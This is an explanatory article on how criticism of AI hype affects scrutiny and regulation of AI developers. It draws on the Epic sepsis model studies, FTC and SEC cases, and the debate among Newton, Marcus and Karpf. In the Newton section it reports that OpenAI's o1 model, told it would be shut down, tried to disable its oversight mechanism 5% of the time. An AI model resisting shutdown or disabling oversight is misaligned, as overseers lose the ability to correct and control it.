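# Public Criticism of AI Hype and Its Effects on AI Safety

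## What do "hype" and "danger" mean in this dispute?

Hype about artificial intelligence (AI) is talk that overstates what the technology can do or will soon do, usually in a way that attracts money, users or political support. Scientists, journalists and campaigners have publicly criticised it for years, and their criticism is now disputed too. Some people say that dismissing AI as overhyped makes the companies that build it look harmless and so spares them scrutiny. Others say warnings that AI could kill everyone advertise the companies' products and help the companies shape the rules.

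Whether a claim about AI is true, who benefits from it, and how it affects outside control of AI companies are separate questions. A chief executive who tells lawmakers that his product is dangerous may be right, may profit from saying so, and may lead them to pass a good law, in any combination.

### The vocabulary

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) uses the philosopher Placani's definition of AI hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". One clear example is the Israeli company Faception, which claims to tell from an image of a face whether someone is a terrorist, untrustworthy or smart. Sharma (2024) reports in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, a paper on systems that purport to do what no AI could do, that the company compares its objectivity to that of a blood test. Other cases are harder to judge. In a clip that Hendrix (2026) played in *How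 to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, a podcast episode from March, Elon Musk forecast that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be no later than the next. That deadline has not passed, so calling the forecast hype is also a prediction.

Criti-hype is the scholar Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts a technology's exaggerated promises and turns them into exaggerated dangers. Sharma illustrates it with emotion recognition, software that purports to read feelings from faces. US Senator Jeff Merkley worried in 2021 that governments could use it to spot dissidents in public places with great accuracy. Research has repeatedly contradicted the theory behind the software, which holds that each inner emotion has a uniform outward expression, so on Sharma's account the senator had taken the vendors' word for what their product does. His worry might lead to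 a ban at protests, which would leave employers free to screen applicants with the same software. (A dissident whom a useless system picks out by mistake is still in trouble, but the remedy is different.)

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines the term as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the National Law Review. Oversight means binding or checkable outside control of developers through laws, audits, liability or inspections. SB 53 is a mild example, and the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill called its approach "very light-touch". Developers above the computing threshold with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency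 report for each model they release. The law also provides for safety incident reporting, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*.

"Danger" covers at least as wide a range as "hype". Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects; the usual example is a superintelligent system that escapes human control and kills everyone. Immediate harms are those that AI systems already cause. *AI Risks* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) mentions hiring systems that give lower ratings to résumés with feminine-coded wording. SB 53 deals mainly with a third kind of danger, catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such an incident would be far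 more severe than biased résumé screening but far less severe than extinction, so a debate that recognises only existential risk and immediate harms leaves it out.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules that should restrain an industry come to serve it. Schneier and Sanders feared one form of it in 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were both asking for regulation. They argued that rules that were expensive to obey would probably preserve the leading companies' market position and restrict competition from start-ups. Cost alone does not prove capture, since an expensive rule may also restrain the companies that can afford it.

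### Four meanings of "AI is overhyped"

The sentence "AI is overhyped" can carry at least four different claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence at all for another.

A speaker who calls AI "hype" may mean that current products don't work. Examples include Faception's face-reading and much of the emotion recognition that employers and police forces buy. Testing each product can often settle this claim, though results for general-purpose models go out of date quickly.

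A speaker who says "hype" may also mean that people exaggerate future capabilities. This argument is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imagined system that could perform every intellectual task a human can. The technology newsletter Disconnect, in *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, calls AGI "little more than a sci-fi dream". Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, coins the term "deep hype" for promises about a future so distant and undefined that almost nobody can check them now. That is a fair point, but it also means that almost nobody can refute them now. The paper is a theoretical analysis of statements by AGI's promoters, and it does not measure how fast the systems improve.

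A third claim is that AI investment is a bubble. Belsunces Gonçalves made it on Hendrix's podcast, where he said that AI cannot deliver the return that such a massive investment requires. This claim is about prices and profits, and a technology can work well even if its investors lose heavily. Hendrix compared the bubble to earlier enthusiasm for railroads and radio stocks, and both of those technologies worked.

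Finally, "overhyped" may mean that the dangers are invented, in which case it matters which dangers are meant. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats the danger that an armed, autonomous AI could wipe out humanity as overestimated, then claims that people massively underestimate the dangers of algorithms already in use.

Someone can hold any one of these views and reject the rest. An investor may think AI shares are absurdly priced and still expect machines to outthink people within a decade. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), doubts that those models can do what their makers hope and plays down the risk of doom. Yet he believes that someone will eventually achieve superintelligence, and Disconnect disagrees with him about that.

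### Who the sceptics are

The journalist Casey Newton sorted the field into two camps, one that thinks AI is real and dangerous, and one that thinks it is fake. Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education and considers himself a sceptic, replied in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* with eight groups, plus a ninth heading for Marcus, who fits several of the groups.

| Riley's heading | What its members generally believe | Some of the people he names |
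|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | LLMs match patterns well but reason and generalise poorly; extra data and computing power alone will not produce AGI | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet |
| Neuroscientists and linguists | LLMs replicate the surface of language, which does not mean that they understand it | Ev Fedorenko, Tom McCoy |
| Sceptics of AI art and literature | Art and writing express something essential to being human | Ted Chiang, Jane Rosenzweig |
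| Sceptics of AI in education | Educational technology overpromises, and AI tempts students to skip the effort of thinking | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer |
| Sociocultural scholars, "the DAIR wing" (after the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded) | AI continues a long history of technology as a tool of oppression; its harms are preventable | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender |
| Sociocultural commentators, "the neo-Luddite wing" | The business model is bad, and so is the effect on labour | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant |
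| Sceptics of AI doom, "the Princeton School" | AI is powerful and can cause harm, but it will not kill everyone; governments should gather evidence and regulate | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |
| Technical sceptics | The systems' capabilities and limits are worth understanding | Sean Trott, Simon Willison |
| Gary Marcus | Scientific, economic and social criticisms together | Marcus himself |

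Riley's classification is one participant's view and isn't based on a survey. He calls it incomplete, lists fields he left out (including economics, the environment, privacy and medicine) and admits that some people in his technical group might reject the label "sceptic". Even so, the people he describes are hard to divide into two camps. In his judgement, only the neo-Luddites come close to thinking AI is fake, and the scholars around DAIR object to AI because they see its power, and that of its promoters, as significant and dangerous. The scientific groups' beliefs are the most likely to become outdated, since a new model can disprove a claim about what LLMs cannot do, while objections to the business model or to the use of AI in art don't depend on how well the next model performs.

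### Belief in AI's power and appetite for rules

People can disagree about how capable AI is, or soon will be, and separately about how much oversight they want. Dividing the answers to each question into high and low gives four positions.

| | Wants more oversight | Wants little oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks AI very capable, or soon to be | Sam Altman, in his public stance of 2023 (Schneier and Sanders) | Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist (Belsunces Gonçalves) |
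| Doubts the larger claims | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Riley) | A coherent position, but Riley describes no group of sceptics that holds it |

Altman's place on the grid is based on what he said in 2023, when critics already doubted his motives. Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" the same year. Belsunces Gonçalves reads it as an example of cyberlibertarianism, the belief that technology brings freedom and progress by itself and that democratic governments stand in the way. That is an opponent's reading, but it puts Andreessen on the side of the grid where one would expect him. Belsunces Gonçalves also treats longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, as partners in this anti-regulatory programme, but Schneier and Sanders associate longtermism with the people who warn of extinction. Each description may fit some people, which is a reason to ask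 each speaker the two questions separately.

Doubt about AI's capability does not by itself imply opposition to regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, think talk of doom is overblown but still want regulation. For Sharma, the doubt is itself the reason to regulate. If a product can never do what its seller promises, the seller is deceiving customers, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, already has power to act against deceptive commercial practices.

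Still, someone who thinks the tools are weak may see nothing in them that justifies the burden of a special law. People can worry about the effects of hype criticism without accusing the critics of holding this view, if they suspect that audiences will come to hold it. Riley does not mention anyone who holds it, but that is weak evidence that nobody does, because he mainly described what sceptics think of the technology and said little about which laws most groups favour.

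### What promises do, true or not

Researchers on technological expectations study how promises affect what people do, whether or not the promises are accurate. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that many ventures depend on the momentum expectations supply, above all while a product has yet to prove its value and investors must keep paying. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarises the mechanism that Borup and colleagues described in 2006, in which a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, and these make its fulfilment more likely. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, refer to the "performative force" of expectations. Hypers also create urgency by stressing the consequences of delay and pressing their followers to act at once, according to Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon (2023) in *Technology hypes*. They add that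 scientists often reject a vision among colleagues but still use it to win funds or legitimacy from politicians. Michalec (2025), in *Will the bubble burst?*, similarly writes that hype mobilises resources, enrols new actors and creates pressure to respond faster. A promise can have these effects without being true, and the Expectations Network, a research group that dates from 2002, observes that early hype is often vastly disproportionate to the eventual results. The field explains how promises gather support better than it measures how much support a given promise gathers. Bareis and colleagues criticise the best-known chart of the process, the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", for its lack of empirical validation.

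### From a public claim to a developer's conduct

A promise about AI can bring in money directly, while a warning or debunking that aims at oversight usually has to work through a longer series of steps. Part of the public comes to believe the claim, and the issue gains salience, which is its rank among the problems that people think important. Lawmakers then take it up and pass a binding rule, and a developer changes its conduct because of the rule. The process can stop at any of these steps. In the United States, Sharma points out, regulation has often failed even with public support, because a separately elected president, two legislative chambers and a committee system make any bill hard to pass. Policymakers there also tend to support regulation only after several conspicuous failures.

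What it means to "help safety" changes along the way:

- A public claim helps if it is accurate about what a system does and what could go wrong, or at least specific enough for other people to check.
- Public belief improves when people's estimates move towards the evidence, which may mean more worry about one product and less about another.
- Greater salience is useful if enough voters care about AI to reward or punish politicians for how they handle it. Attention is scarce, though, and as Bareis remarked on Hendrix's podcast, talk about AI takes space from older problems even when the talk is critical.
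- Lawmakers' attention does some good when hearings and bills deal with the way harm really arises. Merkley's worry about hyper-accurate emotion recognition had a senator's attention and, if Sharma is right, the wrong mechanism.
- For a binding rule, the test is whether it covers the systems and companies that matter, whether someone can enforce it, and whether the leading companies can turn it to their own advantage.
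- A developer's conduct changes for the better when the company tests, discloses, delays or repairs something that it would otherwise have left alone. Only here does anyone become safer.

A claim that helps at one step can hurt at another. An exaggerated warning may move AI up the agenda but lead to a rule against the wrong hazard. An accurate debunking may correct people's beliefs but also make AI seem dull, so that they pay less attention to it.

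Public pressure can also work without national legislation. Researchers, journalists and civil-society groups in the United States spent years attacking predictive policing, software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Sharma credits that pressure with getting police forces in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago to shelve certain systems, although Congress had passed no law against them.

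## How can criticism of AI hype protect people?

Criticism of hype protects people most directly when it stops someone from relying on a product that does not work. The harm usually begins when a vendor overstates what a system can do and a hospital, employer or public agency buys it because of that claim. Staff then act on the system's output, and its mistakes harm patients, job applicants or benefit claimants who had no part in the purchase. An outsider who tests the claim and publishes the result gives the buyer a reason to drop the system or use it differently, and may give a regulator grounds to pursue the seller.

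Buyers could test AI systems themselves, but often don't. Thais (2024) argues in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that exaggerated marketing leaves customers, regulators and outside researchers to work out how well a system performs, although they often lack the expertise or access to do so. In the brief *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, Coyne (2026) writes that fear of missing out also leads public bodies to buy too early, and advises them to look for independent evaluations and run their own tests before they commit. Outside testing can also change what vendors do. Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found racial and gender bias in commercial facial recognition, and Thais considers the study essential in pushing the companies to make their systems safer.

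### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

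Epic reported that its sepsis model had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who will not, as Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. Tossing a coin would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic was claiming, in effect, that its model would rank such a pair correctly about four times in five.

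Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked this on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC of 0.63, meaning that the model ranked a stay with sepsis above one without it in fewer than two pairs out of three. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so about seven alerts in eight were false. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. Only 183 of the patients it did find had gone without timely antibiotics, and staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

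The criticism itself became less accurate when the press reported it. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the sepsis model was correct only 63% of the time, which misreads the AUROC. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently, and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that test by flagging patients whose sepsis doctors have already recognised. Michigan researchers later evaluated the model on 77,000 patients and again found that it often received information only after clinicians suspected sepsis, as the university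 reported in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). According to Tech Brew, Epic replied that the 2021 study had left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before deployment.

Epic released a second version in August 2022. It uses a different statistical method, adopts the international consensus definition of sepsis, and lets each hospital adjust the model using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems.

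| | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 2, four health systems, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC that Epic reported | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUROC that outside researchers found | 0.63 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 60% (the researchers set the alert threshold to produce this) |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 13–26% |

The two columns use different definitions of sepsis, so they are only roughly comparable. But the researchers also ran both versions on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site. This time the study supported the vendor's figure. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The model also needs a blood count to produce reliable scores in the first hour, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for the illness before they had one.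 The study was not designed to test whether the alerts save lives.

The critical Michigan study may not have prompted the improvement. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had begun work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the study came out. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that doctors tuned out the old model's alerts or hospitals turned them off, but by Epic's own count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, four years after the study.

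Some of Epic's other products have the same problem. Patel and colleagues pooled the outside tests of its predictive models and found that version 1 of the sepsis model averaged 0.65. The models for hospital readmission and end-of-life care also fell short of the company's figures, while the one that predicts when a patient will deteriorate came within 0.01 of Epic's figure. According to TechTarget, Epic responded that most of the studies covered first-generation models. That is true of the sepsis studies, but their results still matter to any hospital that runs the first-generation model.

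The sepsis example is weakest as evidence that people were harmed. The 2021 study counted alerts and diagnoses, but did not estimate how many patients died or suffered because a hospital had trusted the model. Doctors were already treating many of the patients the model missed. The researchers did establish that hospitals were getting much less help than they had reason to expect, along with thousands of false alarms.

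### Enforcement against false claims

Regulators can go further than researchers and make a seller pay. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", as Claims Journal reported in *FTC Announces Crackdown on Deceptive AI Claims, Schemes* (2024).

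The best-known defendant was DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024), by the privacy group EPIC, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal service. Three other companies, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, promised customers passive income from online shops. Ascend alone allegedly took at least $25 million, according to PPC Land's *FTC launches Operation AI Comply to combat deceptive AI claims and schemes*. In 2025 the FTC won permanent bans against Ascend and Ecommerce Empire Builders and had FBA Machine shut down, as Werner records in an update to *FTC Cracks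 Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes*.

These orders took money and customers away from people who were allegedly cheating the public. But the law firm Arnold & Porter considered four of the five cases unremarkable apart from their connection to AI, since the FTC has long pursued get-rich-quick schemes (*FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses*, 2024). None of the defendants was a frontier developer.

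The fifth case was against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The FTC complained that the tool let users generate fake product reviews, and a 2024 consent order stopped the company from offering the feature. On 22 December 2025 the FTC, by then under a chairman appointed by President Trump, set the order aside. It said that Rytr's alleged conduct had not broken the law and that the order burdened innovation without benefiting consumers, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. This was the agency's first action under a White House plan that directed it to review its past orders on AI. The FTC added that it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*. The change of administration had therefore not ended enforcement against false claims,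 since the Rytr order concerned how customers might misuse a working product.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, has a similar campaign against "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims to use AI. In March 2024 it announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia for $225,000 and Global Predictions for $175,000. The SEC said Delphia had falsely claimed to feed its clients' data into an investment algorithm. The cases also continued under the new administration. In April 2025 the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were allegedly doing it by hand.

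### Prediction and generation in *AI Snake Oil*

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose policy programme treats AI as "normal technology", offer a way to judge which claims deserve the most suspicion. In *AI Snake Oil*, they ask readers to imagine a world in which "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, lorries and spacecraft, so every argument about vehicles ends in confusion. They think the word "AI" causes the same confusion, according to *AI Scams Are the Point*, a largely critical review in The New Republic.

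Narayanan and Kapoor most want to separate predictive AI from generative AI. Predictive AI forecasts what will happen to people, or what they will do, so that an institution can decide how to treat them. Courts use it to set bail, employers to screen applicants and welfare agencies to look for fraud. Generative AI produces text, images and other media. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that generative systems can do impressive things, though they worry about false answers and deepfakes. They judge predictive systems most harshly, arguing that many cannot do what their sellers promise.

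Critics of AI hype give several reasons to doubt models that predict what people will do. A prediction leads to a decision, and the decision changes the outcome. For example, a court that jails someone because of a risk score never learns whether that person would have offended if released. Agencies also apply models to people unlike those in the training data. And people learn to game the system. Some hiring software gave different results when an applicant put on glasses or a scarf for a video interview. The critics think more data would not solve the problem, because databases leave out too much of what shapes people's lives.

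The harm is much better documented here than in the sepsis case. In the Netherlands, the authorities falsely accused 30,000 parents of benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021. Michigan wrongly collected $21 million through automated decisions between 2013 and 2015. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, criticism of such systems should stay valid longer than criticism of chatbots, because the same obstacles will limit the next model. But their pessimism does not apply to every prediction. Sepsis is a bodily process, and Epic's second attempt to forecast it was clearly better than the first.

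One proposal is to reduce demand for AI snake oil by informing buyers and repairing the underfunded institutions that turn to it. The New Republic objects that this assumes buyers want a system that works. A police department may be content with one that sends officers where they already meant to go, and proof that it is inaccurate won't change the department's mind. The objection resembles the scholar Ben Green's case against relying on AI literacy. Testing is still useful, but someone other than the buyer may have to act on the results.

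### Hype as a reason to replace people

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further and reject the term "AI", calling it a marketing term that covers at least five kinds of automation: making decisions, classifying, recommending, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images. Selling them all under one name makes the less impressive kinds seem more credible. Someone who has had a fluent conversation with a chatbot may find it easier to believe that a computer can decide who should receive benefits. Bender and Hanna suggest talking about "automation" instead, and asking exactly what a given product automates.

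Critics worry mainly that AI hype makes it easier to justify replacing workers. A manager who believes that software can do a job, or can persuade others that it can, has a reason to cut staff whether or not the software is any good. Stable careers then give way to gig work, governments shed personnel, and the public gets a poor imitation of a service that people used to provide. Debunking the hype interrupts this process by removing the excuse for the cuts.

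Scherer makes a similar point about layoffs in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*. He believes that many companies that say they have replaced workers with AI would have dismissed them anyway, and notes that some later rehired the same people or brought in gig workers. He also calls this "AI-washing", but the SEC uses the term differently. It is hard to establish how common the practice is because outsiders cannot see a company's motives. The argument also depends on the software being bad. If a program does a translator's work well enough for the client, the translator still loses the job, and exposing hype would not help. Anyone who wants to help has to talk about wages, ownership or unemployment insurance.

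### Overestimating AI as the larger danger

Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, thinks the main danger comes from people who overestimate AI. He makes the same complaint about politicians who criticise the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders warned in a report that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. His staff got that number mainly by asking ChatGPT to analyse job descriptions.

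The financial part of the argument is that criticising AI hype would cool the market earlier, while losses were still small. Belief that AI will soon transform the economy has pushed up technology shares until eight companies account for nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Scherer expects the largest technology firms to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, with a growing share of it borrowed. Many of the loans behind data centres fall due within a few years. If revenue has not arrived by then, borrowers default, share prices fall, and workers and pensioners who never chose to bet on AI lose money. A crash could happen even if AI eventually transforms the economy, but more slowly than lenders expect.

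Scherer supports this with the much stronger claim that the technology barely works. He writes that AI has produced no measurable gain in productivity across the economy, that most companies see no return on their investment, and that in one 2025 study generative AI slowed programmers by 19%.

The figures from the summer of 2026 are more mixed. Reuters reported in August, citing a single source, that annualised revenue at Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion the same month. These sums are evidence against the claim that the products do not work, but revenue is not profit, and Scherer's point is that the leading developers lose billions. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks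 with some independence), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

Programming shows the same split. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. These results are far better than a 19% slowdown, but they also fall far short of the transformation that investors are paying for.

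Customers are buying AI tools, but many cannot yet point to a gain. This weakens Scherer's claim that the tools are useless, but not his bubble argument, which depends on whether revenue grows faster than the debts fall due. The bubble argument still doesn't show that overestimating AI is the larger danger. To show that, Scherer would need to compare a crash with the harm that more capable systems could do, and he mostly dismisses such harm as speculation.

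### Harm from products that work

In most of these cases, the product did less than its seller claimed or its user believed. This is true even of the wrongful arrests that Bender and Hanna describe. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because they trusted an incorrect facial recognition match.

But the same chapter of *The AI Con* condemns apps that "undress" people in photographs, which students use to harass and bully their classmates. Those apps harm people by doing what they advertise. Similarly, in its original complaint, the FTC objected to Rytr's tool because it could produce convincing fake reviews. Testing the sellers' claims would have confirmed them in both cases, and a law against deceiving customers is poorly suited to products that give customers what they paid for but harm other people.

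The same is true of the dangers that people fear from the most capable models. If a model can help an attacker break into a power grid, an accurate test will confirm the developer's claim, but the grid will be no safer until somebody restricts the model or repairs the grid. The record on sepsis alerts and robot lawyers is good evidence that debunking protects people from systems that work badly, but it provides very little evidence about how to protect them from systems that are dangerous because they work well.

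## Does calling AI overhyped spare its developers scrutiny?

A critic who shows that one AI product works badly can be right about the product and still leave listeners thinking that AI in general is too feeble to worry about. Some writers believe this impression does the industry a favour. Their argument has four premises:

1. Journalists, voters and lawmakers pay attention to a problem according to how much they think is at stake.
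2. Hearing that AI is overhyped makes them think less is at stake.
3. When they pay less attention, governments pass weaker rules.
4. Weaker rules suit the companies that develop AI.

If all four hold, people who call AI overhyped help its developers escape scrutiny. They need not mean to. A critic who loathes OpenAI could help it in exactly this way, so proof of his sincerity would not answer the charge, and neither would proof that he was right about the technology. (Executives and officials who dismiss AI's dangers raise a separate question, since some of them openly oppose new rules.)

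Weaker rules usually suit developers, although Schneier and Sanders worry that expensive rules could help established ones by keeping out start-ups. It is much less certain that the word "overhyped" makes people think less is at stake, because many of the critics who use it go on to describe serious harm.

### Newton and the sceptics

Casey Newton divided AI critics into two camps in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024. He had just attended the Curve, a Berkeley conference for engineers, safety researchers and people who had worked in government. He left thinking that critics who work on AI or study it tend to find it dangerous, while those who write about it from outside tend to find it fake.

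Newton complained that the outsiders dwell on what chatbots get wrong, such as the number of r's in "strawberry", and so miss that the systems are becoming both more useful and more harmful. As evidence of the harm, he cited Amazon's chief security officer, CJ Moses, who said that attempted attacks had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day within six or seven months. Moses was discussing how attackers use generative AI, but his figures do not show how many of the attacks used it. Newton also cited OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. When testers led the model to believe that they were monitoring it and would shut it down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the oversight mechanism 5% of the time. Newton thought this was probably no reason to panic, because OpenAI had left the model free to be devious.

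He feared that scepticism would make people complacent, because those who expect the bubble to pop will not plan for a world in which it doesn't. But he did not claim that sceptics had weakened any rule, and he agreed with Gary Marcus, his main target, that AI needs a dedicated regulator.

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus expected the returns from building ever larger language models to diminish, but wrote that he would not bet the whole species on it. He argued that if there was even a 5% chance he was wrong, governments should start preparing at once, because a global treaty tends to take a decade. He also objected to the assumption that an overrated system can't be dangerous. In his view, a model that can't tell fact from falsehood is still good for propaganda, and one that generates false information becomes very dangerous if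 an army uses it to choose targets.

Newton conceded that Marcus does not exactly call AI fake, but said Marcus's arguments are useful to people who do. Marcus thought this a disgraceful way to argue, and compared it to saying that Taylor Swift doesn't endorse murder but some murderers probably like her music. On blame, Marcus has the stronger argument. But the scrutiny argument is about effects, and readers can draw conclusions that the writer rejects. Neither man offers evidence about what sceptical essays lead readers to believe, which would need to be tested in messaging experiments.

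Dave Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, replied that doubt is a form of scrutiny. His *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* distinguishes two ways a new technology can go wrong. It may work as intended but have unexpected results at scale, or institutions may come to depend on it while it is still flawed.

Karpf's example of dependence on a flawed product is ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012 the New York Times asked whether the sensors threatened privacy, taking for granted that they worked. In 2024 the newspaper reported on an audit that found the system was wasting New York police officers' time. By then, according to Karpf, police departments had spent millions on a product whose error rates were always too high, and officers had harassed people because of it. If people had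 doubted the product earlier, the company would have faced more scrutiny.

Karpf is more skeptical of speakers who have more power. He doesn't much care if the founder of a tiny start-up promises to reform education within a decade, but he would scrutinize the same founder if the Department of Education were about to award a multi-billion-dollar grant. He also cites Elon Musk, who told people not to invest in high-speed rail because his Boring Company would soon make trains irrelevant. Karpf reads this as an attempt to block a competing public project, so believing Musk would have helped his company.

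Karpf's argument, like others for debunking hype, is less useful when the product works. He admits that GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3, but says he is not convinced that such successes are central to where the industry is going. People who worry about what a very capable model could do would disagree, because their concern is with those gains in capability.

In *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, the technology writer Edward Ongweso Jr. (2024) argues that asking whether AI is "real" directs attention to press releases, product launches and user numbers, and away from the companies' finances and the harm they do. On this view, Newton is the one sparing the developers scrutiny. Newton had also been too trusting before, according to Disconnect. In January 2024 he said on his own podcast that he deeply regretted having tried to keep an open mind about cryptocurrency.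 That is a reason to read him carefully, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about AI.

### An agency with 100 hours

A small model shows why both sides can describe something real. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that an agency has 100 hours to divide among the problems in its charge, and that it divides them in proportion to how much harm it thinks each one could do. It assigns 20 points of perceived harm to catastrophic AI risk, 20 to immediate AI harms and 60 to everything else. The hours for any problem are then

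hours = 100 × (points for that problem) ÷ (points for all problems).

With 100 points in total, AI receives 40 hours. Now a critic persuades the agency that AI is overhyped.

| Effect of the criticism on perceived harm | Points: catastrophic, immediate, other | Hours on catastrophic risk | Hours on immediate harms | All AI hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 20, 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Halves catastrophic risk | 10, 20, 60 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
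| Halves catastrophic risk, raises immediate harms to 30 | 10, 30, 60 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Halves both | 10, 10, 60 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

The effect on scrutiny depends on what the critic says besides "overhyped". If he only debunks talk of catastrophe, the agency spends about seven fewer hours scrutinizing AI. If he also persuades the agency that biased hiring software or unsafe chatbots do more harm than it had thought, the hours stay the same, provided that he adds as many points for these harms as he removes for catastrophe. If the agency concludes that AI can't do any harm, great or small, it spends 15 fewer hours.

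When the critic only debunks catastrophe, the agency spends about nine fewer hours on catastrophe, but only about two of those hours go to immediate AI harms. The rest go to problems unrelated to AI, because those made up three-quarters of the agency's other concerns. Less talk of doom would probably, by itself, help people already harmed by algorithms only modestly.

Many real agencies, however, take up a problem only when it seems serious enough. If this agency ignored anything below 15 points, halving the points for catastrophic risk would leave that risk with no hours, and AI's total would fall to 25. Even if AI's total doesn't change, the agency may examine different companies. It may spend most of the thirty hours for immediate harms on firms that sell tenant screening or face recognition, and inspect the companies that train the largest models less than before.

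Marcus and Karpf both aim to make people more concerned about AI's present harms and less convinced by the sales pitch. The model cannot show whether their audiences take in both points.

### *Nature* and the small chance of disaster

In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It described stories about existential risk as fearmongering and asked for serious discussion of actual risks and action to address them. It also claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

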